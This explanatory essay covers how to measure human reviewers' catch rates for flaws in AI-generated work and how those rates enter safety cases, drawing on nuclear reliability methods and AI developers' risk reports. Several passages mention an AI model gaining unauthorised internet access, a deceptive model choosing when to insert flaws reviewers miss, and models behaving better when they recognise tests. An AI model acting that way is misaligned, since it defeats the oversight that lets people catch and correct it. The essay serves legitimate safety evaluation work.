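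| Reviewer | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Neutral | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Ready to object | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |

All three reviewers are equally good at telling flawed items from sound ones. A critic model that moved a team from the first row to the second would make the team more willing to object, but no better at telling the two apart. A hospital might get the same result by telling its pharmacists to query more lists.

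The experts who checked the teaching-video scores had a catch rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which give a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the planted scores and wrongly objected to about 29% of the sound ones. Which result is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The deference baseline may still beat both on plain accuracy.

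The formulas assume that flawed and sound items produce bell-shaped distributions of suspicion with the same spread, which may not be true. They also give no usable result if a reviewer catches every flawed item or raises no false alarms, because *z* is infinite at 100% and 0%. A common remedy is to add half an item to each count and one to each total, so that 20 catches out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21.

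### Estimating the errors that remain

Software testers have also used planted errors to estimate how many natural errors a program still contains. Suppose they plant 20 errors, and a review finds 15 of those along with 30 natural ones. The reviewers found three quarters of the planted errors. If they also found three quarters of the natural errors, then:

natural errors in total = natural errors found × errors planted / planted errors found = 30 × 20 / 15 = 40

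About ten natural errors remain, as well as the five planted ones that the testers must remove.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, explains the method by comparing it to counting fish. Wildlife officers tag 1,000 chub and release them into a lake. If anglers then catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, the lake has about 6,000 untagged chub. These figures can be used to estimate the number of trout only if trout are as easy to catch as chub. Likewise, planted errors can be used to estimate the number of natural errors only if natural errors are as easy to find.

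The estimate is uncertain even if planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. The exact 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 20 is 51% to 91%, which gives a total of about 33 to 59 natural errors, with 3 to 29 remaining. If natural errors are harder to find, the estimate is also biased. For example, if the reviewers find natural errors only half as often as planted ones, or 37.5% of the time, then there were 80 natural errors and 50 remain, five times the original estimate of the number remaining.

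*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, an older study, gave the method some support. Researchers planted errors one at a time in 17 Pascal programs that all did the same job, which produced 408 faulty versions. They found that planted and natural errors were about equally hard to find, as measured by the time until a program failed. But errors of the same type varied in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

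The assumption failed badly in Venkat and Anjali's database experiment. Their automated check withheld 89% of the planted errors on average (70% to 100%, depending on the kind), but only 43.7%, or about 179, of the 410 wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. Someone who knew only the 179 and the 89% would have estimated that 23 of about 202 wrong answers had got through, when 231 actually had.

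Even the 89% partly reflected the check's general readiness to withhold answers. Depending on the kind of error, the check had already withheld 33% to 42% of the same answers before Venkat and Anjali altered them. Without testing the unaltered answers, they would have credited the check with catching errors in answers it would have withheld anyway.

One way the hospital can test the assumption is to have experts search a batch of old lists thoroughly, then put the lists with the natural errors they found back into the pharmacists' queue, on a system where no list can reach a patient. If the pharmacists catch 75% of the planted errors but only 50% of these natural ones, the planted errors are too easy. These natural errors may still be easier to catch than the average natural error, since the experts found them.

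A second team can also review the same lists independently. Suppose the first team found 30 natural errors and the second found 24, including 16 that the first team also found. The first team then caught 67% of the errors the second team found, which is fairly close to its 75% for planted errors. With only 24 errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 67% may also be too high, because both teams will tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, as people and AI agents did in code review.

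Finally, the testers can mix planted and natural errors and ask experienced pharmacists who took no part in the exercise to tell them apart. If the pharmacists can, the planted errors differ visibly from the natural ones, and the testers should find out how before planting more. Even if they can't, one kind might still be easier to notice in a full list, so the testers should also compare the catch rates.

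## How the results enter a safety case

A company that has measured how often its reviewers miss errors still has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of hazardous plants have written safety cases for decades. Britain has required one for every offshore oil platform since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

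*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to the most capable AI models and names four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope and objectives produce a main claim, such as "this agent will put very few serious flaws into our payment software this year". The argument divides the main claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and each needs evidence, such as a test result or a log.

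Engineers also look for defeaters, which are doubts that would break the argument even if all the evidence were accurate. For example, if the planted flaws were much easier to spot than natural ones, an accurate finding that reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted flaws would be weak evidence that they can catch natural ones.

### How other industries count human error

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the frequency of an initial fault by the probability that each safeguard fails, and some of those safeguards are people. Suppose a pump fails once in ten years, and operators then have half an hour to start a backup. If they fail one time in 100, the plant loses cooling about once in 1,000 years. Estimating the probability that people will fail at such tasks is called human reliability analysis.

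Its best-known method, THERP, comes from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. An analyst splits a job into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each step, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. For routine checks of other people's work, the handbook puts the chance of missing an error at 10% for a checker with written instructions and 20% for one without. Swain and Guttmann gave both figures an uncertainty factor of five, so the actual rate for the first could be anywhere from 2% to 50%.

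HEART, a British method from the 1980s, starts with an error probability for the general type of task and multiplies it for each unfavourable condition. Too little time to notice and correct mistakes can multiply the probability by up to 11. Railways and air traffic control have their own versions of HEART.

Critics point out that many of these probabilities rest on expert judgment, because serious accidents are too rare to provide much data. In benchmark exercises, teams that analysed the same task have produced estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more. The methods work best for slips and omissions in a known procedure, and less well when people misunderstand the situation, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, where operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they believed the reactor had too much. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel argues that an action has no stable error probability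 of its own, because the surrounding conditions largely determine whether people succeed.

Planted errors answer the first criticism fairly well. A software company can plant a hundred flaws in its reviewers' ordinary work and count the misses, whereas a nuclear plant can't stage a hundred real accidents. Hollnagel's criticism still applies, because a miss rate is valid only for the conditions in which the company measured it.

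### A sample argument

In this invented example, an AI agent proposes changes to a company's payment software, and a programmer must approve each change before it goes live. The company decides it can tolerate an average of 20 seriously flawed changes going live each year, because it can usually reverse them before customers lose money.

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
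| The agent proposes at most 10,000 changes a year | The activity log, and a limit that blocks any more | Another team starts using the agent without the limit |
| 0.5% of the changes have a serious flaw | Experts examined 2,000 random changes and found 10 | The experts missed some flaws |
| Reviewers miss 20% of the serious flaws | They caught 80 of 100 planted flaws in ordinary work | Natural flaws are harder to spot |
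| Nothing goes live without approval | Engineers tried to get around the approval step and failed | The agent finds a way that the engineers overlooked |
| Reviewers' objections take effect | None of 300 rejected changes went live | Managers overrule reviewers before a deadline |

If all five claims hold, the expected number of flawed changes that go live is:

changes × flaw rate × miss rate = 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.20 = 10

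That is well below 20. But 80 catches out of 100 are compatible with a true catch rate from about 71% to 87%, by the exact method for confidence limits. At 71%, reviewers would miss 29% of the flaws and about 15 would get through, which is still below 20, so the company can still defend its main claim.

It treats the flaw rate as exact, but that rate also comes from a sample. Ten flawed changes in 2,000 are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.92%.

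| Flaw rate used | Miss rate used | Flawed changes that go live each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (measured) | 20% (measured) | 10 |
| 0.5% (measured) | 29% (limit) | about 15 |
| 0.92% (limit) | 29% (limit) | about 27 |

The main claim fails in the last row, which assumes bad luck in both samples. This assumption lets the company be at least 95% confident that the average is no higher than about 27, because each of the two limits has up to a 2.5% chance of being too optimistic.

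The company could fix this by collecting more data, and having the experts examine more changes would help more than planting more flaws. If it planted four times as many flaws and again measured an 80% catch rate, the figure in the last row would fall to about 22. If the experts instead examined four times as many changes and again found 0.5% flawed, the figure would fall just below 20. Examining 8,000 changes thoroughly may cost more than the company wants to spend, in which case it could use the agent for fewer changes.

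More data from the planted test wouldn't settle whether reviewers catch natural flaws as often as planted ones. The automated check in Venkat and Anjali's database experiment caught natural flaws only half as often. If the same were true of the company's reviewers, they would catch 40% of natural flaws, and about 30 flawed changes would go live each year. That gap would be a bigger problem than sampling error in the planted test.

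### When the critic and the person miss the same flaws

The company now adds a critic model, which reads each change first and comments on possible flaws. The critic misses 30% of serious flaws, and we assume for simplicity that the programmers fix everything it finds. A flaw goes live only if both the critic and the person miss it.

If the human reviewer and the AI model missed errors independently, their joint miss rate would be 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%, and only 3 of the 50 flawed changes would go live. A safety case that multiplies the two miss rates depends on this independence.

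Nuclear analysts face the same problem when a second operator checks the first, and THERP has a standard correction for it. If *N* is the second person's usual error probability, the probability that they err after the first person has failed is (1 + 19*N*)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6*N*)/7 for moderate dependence, (1 + *N*)/2 for high dependence, and 1 for complete dependence. With the company's *N* of 0.20, these probabilities are 0.24, about 0.31, 0.60, and 1, respectively.

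| Dependence on the critic | Share of the critic's misses that the person also misses | Flawed changes that go live, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3 |
| Low | 24% | about 4 |
| Moderate | 31% | about 5 |
| High | 60% | 9 |
| Complete | 100% | 15 |

Without a critic, 10 flaws would have gone live. The critic hardly helps when dependence is high, and it does harm when dependence is complete, because programmers who treat a lack of warnings from the critic as approval stop catching flaws they would have found themselves.

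CRBugBench, the code-review benchmark, gives a rough estimate of where real reviewers might fall on THERP's scale of dependence. People missed 50% of all its bugs, but 64% of those the best agent missed. With *N* = 0.50, the THERP formulas give 57% for moderate dependence and 75% for high dependence, so the benchmark's 64% lies between the two. This estimate covers only the tendency of people and the agent to find the same bugs difficult, not any change in people's behaviour when they see a critic's comments.

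The company can avoid choosing a level by planting flaws before the critic's review, letting the critic and the programmers work as usual, and counting how many flaws survive both. This measures the joint miss rate directly. Separate miss rates for the critic and the programmers are still useful for deciding which of the two to improve.

### Changes that make the evidence lapse

The sample argument covers the agent, the reviewers, their workload and their tools. If any of these changes, some of the evidence may no longer apply, but the company doesn't have to gather all of it again.

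| Change | What it puts in doubt | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new model writes the changes | The flaw rate, the kinds of flaw and reviewers' alertness | Have experts examine a new random sample, then plant flaws like the ones they find |
| Other people review | The catch rate | Plant the same kinds of flaw in the new people's work |
| Reviewers get more changes per day | The catch rate | Repeat the planted test at the new load |
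| The review screen or the critic changes | The catch rate and the false alarm rate | Assign old and new versions at random and compare |
| A kind of flaw appears that the test left out | The catch rate for that kind | Plant that kind, and assume reviewers miss all of it until then |

A company that keeps its old catch rate after a model upgrade needs evidence from earlier experiments that changes of that size leave a model's relevant behaviour much the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted such evidence in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued from the similarity between Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but METR judged the changes in scale and training too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one.

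Even a better model may require a new test of the people, since its remaining flaws may be subtler.

It makes sense to test reviewers at several workloads before the company needs them to work at those levels. If reviewers catch 80% of planted flaws at 20 changes a day and 55% at 40, the company can write a daily limit into its safety case. Without these tests, it will probably discover the drop in a busy month, when it has the least time to run them.

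The evidence can also become outdated even if nothing in the table changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. The paper also cites early evidence that people who use AI for long periods lose skills in a similar way. Reviewers who stop writing code may therefore become worse at checking it over a year or two.

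Regular planting can reveal such a decline, but slowly if the batches are small. Suppose the company plants 20 flaws every quarter and investigates whenever reviewers catch 12 or fewer. If the true catch rate is still 80%, it will investigate needlessly about 3% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 60%, one quarter's batch will trigger an investigation only 58% of the time, and the chance of at least one investigation over two quarters is about 83%. A company that needs to detect the decline in less than six months would have to plant more flaws in each batch.

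### How much review a system needs

Reviewing all 10,000 changes is expensive, so a company might send people only the cases that are most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to decide how many cases people must review for the whole system to reach a required reliability.

They run an AI agent on representative cases and record its answers. They use some of the cases to choose, from a set of possible rules for calling in a person, the cheapest one that reaches the target. Then they freeze the rule and test it on other cases, because a rule chosen from many has probably benefited from luck in the cases used to choose it. The resulting "deployment profile" lists the reliability, the share of cases that people review, the cost, and the assumptions behind these figures.

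The quality of human review is one of the inputs. A company can enter a measured or an assumed success rate, but it has to state the rate either way. This makes a gap in the evidence easier to see than in a safety case that merely mentions a reviewer.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the agent searched an intensive-care patient's records to decide whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and the rule then either accepted the verdict or passed the case to a clinician.

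Alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher score would need 96 more reviews per 1,000 patients. A likely reason is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

The number of cases clinicians need to review depends on how many errors they correct. Raising GPT-5.4 from 72.8% to 76% means correcting 32 more cases in 1,000. Clinicians reviewing random cases would need to see about 12% of them if they corrected every error they saw, and 24% if they corrected half. The actual requirement was higher than both. This could be because the calculation assumed imperfect reviewers, included a margin for statistical uncertainty, or used a poor confidence signal. A hospital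 that assumed perfect clinicians could plan for too few reviews and still believe it had met the target.

For the payment software, a company can replay saved runs if people review only finished work, but it has to run the agent again if they intervene earlier, because their corrections change what the agent does next. The method can also limit the worst losses and not only the average, which matters because a flaw that empties customers' accounts should count for more than one that misprints a receipt.

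### What AI developers publish

OpenAI wants written safety arguments for training as well as for release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

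OpenAI's later document, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own alignment as use widens. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news summary, describes people who investigate alerts and, after release, work with AI agents to look for misuse, but it gives no catch rate for them.

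According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has strict controls during research partly because training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody examines one by one. For most of those actions, the human catch rate is zero unless an automated monitor flags them to a person. A safety case would then need an end-to-end catch rate for the monitor and the people who read its alerts.

The summary also describes an incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. This is evidence that the process can work, but we can learn little from one success about how often it does. The incident also shows that a catch rate doesn't measure how long it takes to stop an agent, which can do a lot while someone investigates.

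OpenAI gives outside developers similar advice. *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of its developer documentation, warns that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and recommends human approval for consequential actions. A developer who follows this sensible advice still has to find out how often the person approves problematic actions that the monitor missed.

#### Anthropic's risk reports

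Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer in form to a safety case. Its misalignment section has eight numbered claims, a core argument that connects them, and a list of limitations. Some claims address whether the models are likely to have dangerous tendencies, and others address whether Anthropic would prevent the harm if they did.

In its claims about prevention, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if it is unknown and pervasive. So the company has less confidence in its safeguards when the model might work against them across contexts.

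An appendix lists reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) among the measures that can block harmful actions. Anthropic writes about three pages on evaluating its automated monitoring but less than one on these reviews, and the table of contents lists no separate evaluation of them. That leaves little room to describe a test of the human or AI reviewers.

METR's review of the earlier report on Opus 4.6 gives more detail on how Anthropic uses human judgment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

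In one case, METR gave credit to a human review whose catch rate hadn't been measured. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power, but the scan failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic's staff then did a basic check that those tasks didn't look more worrying than the rest, and METR wrote that this substantially reduced its uncertainty. An unmeasured review seems reasonable for covering a small gap in other evidence, but it would be much weaker support for a main safeguard.

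Another argument relied on employees noticing a problem by chance. Anthropic thought that if information that could spread misaligned behaviour reached hundreds of running copies of the model, somebody would probably come across it. METR agreed for use within the company. If 200 employees see such a message and each has an independent 2% chance of recognising the problem, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. But METR also warned that a text might look harmless to people and still affect a model, in which case having more readers would not help.

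METR also questioned how Anthropic had collected its staff's opinions. Sixteen employees answered a survey on whether the model could soon replace a junior researcher, and five initially thought this was likely or already possible. After the company followed up with those five, all changed their answers. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Testers should avoid pressuring a reviewer when they ask them to reconsider an apparent miss.

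METR advised Anthropic to red-team its review processes, including pull request reviews. One way to do this would be to plant flaws in proposed changes. METR also recommended using several different models for important reviews, so that no single model's blind spot or collusion would decide the result, and having people verify the models' judgments. METR's published review gives no catch rate for human reviewers.

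METR has also reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Outsiders who see only a report can find a gap in its argument, but they can't tell whether a company's programmers read the code they approve.

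Closer access may improve this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. OpenAI describes their work as complementing its safety cases. One of the organisations, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers. Another, METR, plans to test the company's monitors. The four claims concern models and monitoring, and none gives the rate at which people catch the problems that reach them.

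### Whether human review should count

As far as these sources describe it, neither company's published material includes a measured miss rate for human reviewers, as the sample argument does. People disagree about how useful such a rate would be.

One view is that a safety case should give credit for review once somebody has measured how well it works. Industries with long experience of safety cases include human error because leaving it out would make their estimates worse, and a software company can measure human error far more directly than a nuclear plant can. METR's advice to red-team code review fits this view, since there would be little reason to test a safeguard that could never receive credit. People who hold this view can still accept the limits described above by using the lower bound, assessing each kind of flaw separately, and withdrawing the credit when conditions change.

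A stricter approach gives human review no credit against a capable model that means to deceive. The sample calculation treats flaws as accidents that occur at a steady rate, but a deceptive model could choose when to insert a flaw and pick the kind that reviewers most often miss. It might behave well for 9,999 changes and badly once, so neither the flaw rate nor the average miss rate would measure the risk. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. Anthropic later told METR that the experiment had problems and that the true performance was probably lower.

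Companies can test part of this concern with the "oversight red-teaming" described earlier, using a capable model as the saboteur. If reviewers catch 30% of its best attempts, a safety case that assumes a 30% catch rate is easier to defend than one that assumes 80% or zero. But the model in the test may try less hard than a deceptive model would, and its successor may be better at sabotage. For a sufficiently capable model, no current test could establish a useful lower bound on the catch rate.

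A safety case that gives human review no credit must rely more on other claims, chiefly that the model doesn't want to cause harm or isn't able to, and those claims are also open to doubt. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about Anthropic's alignment tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Someone who distrusts this kind of evidence as well as the evidence about review may have to conclude that nobody can yet make the case, and that the company should give the model less access. The company can still keep its reviewers even if the safety case gives them no credit.

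Ben Green's objection to required human oversight doesn't depend on deception. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to perform the functions these policies give them. The requirement then creates a false sense of security. It makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shift blame to the employee who approved the result.

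The payment software example shows how this could happen. Without any review, a company that tolerates 20 flawed changes in 10,000 could use only an agent with a flaw rate of 0.2% or less. If it assumes that reviewers catch 95% of the flaws, it can accept an agent with a flaw rate of 4%. But if the reviewers actually catch only 50%, 200 flawed changes in 10,000 go live, ten times the company's limit. The reviewers still help, but because the company overestimated them, it accepted an agent with 20 times the flaw rate it would have allowed without review.

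*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that having a person oversee an AI agent doesn't make the oversight reliable, and that people who must approve one action after another can stop paying attention to what they approve. It proposes designing agents and workplaces around what overseers need, for example with tools for following what an agent is doing and rotations that help overseers stay attentive. A test with planted errors could show whether those measures raise the catch rate.

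Green's remedy would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review that justification. A measured catch rate could form part of the evidence, so Green's position is compatible with giving credit for tested review. But even if the reviewers performed well, the public could still decide that an algorithm should not be used in the decision.
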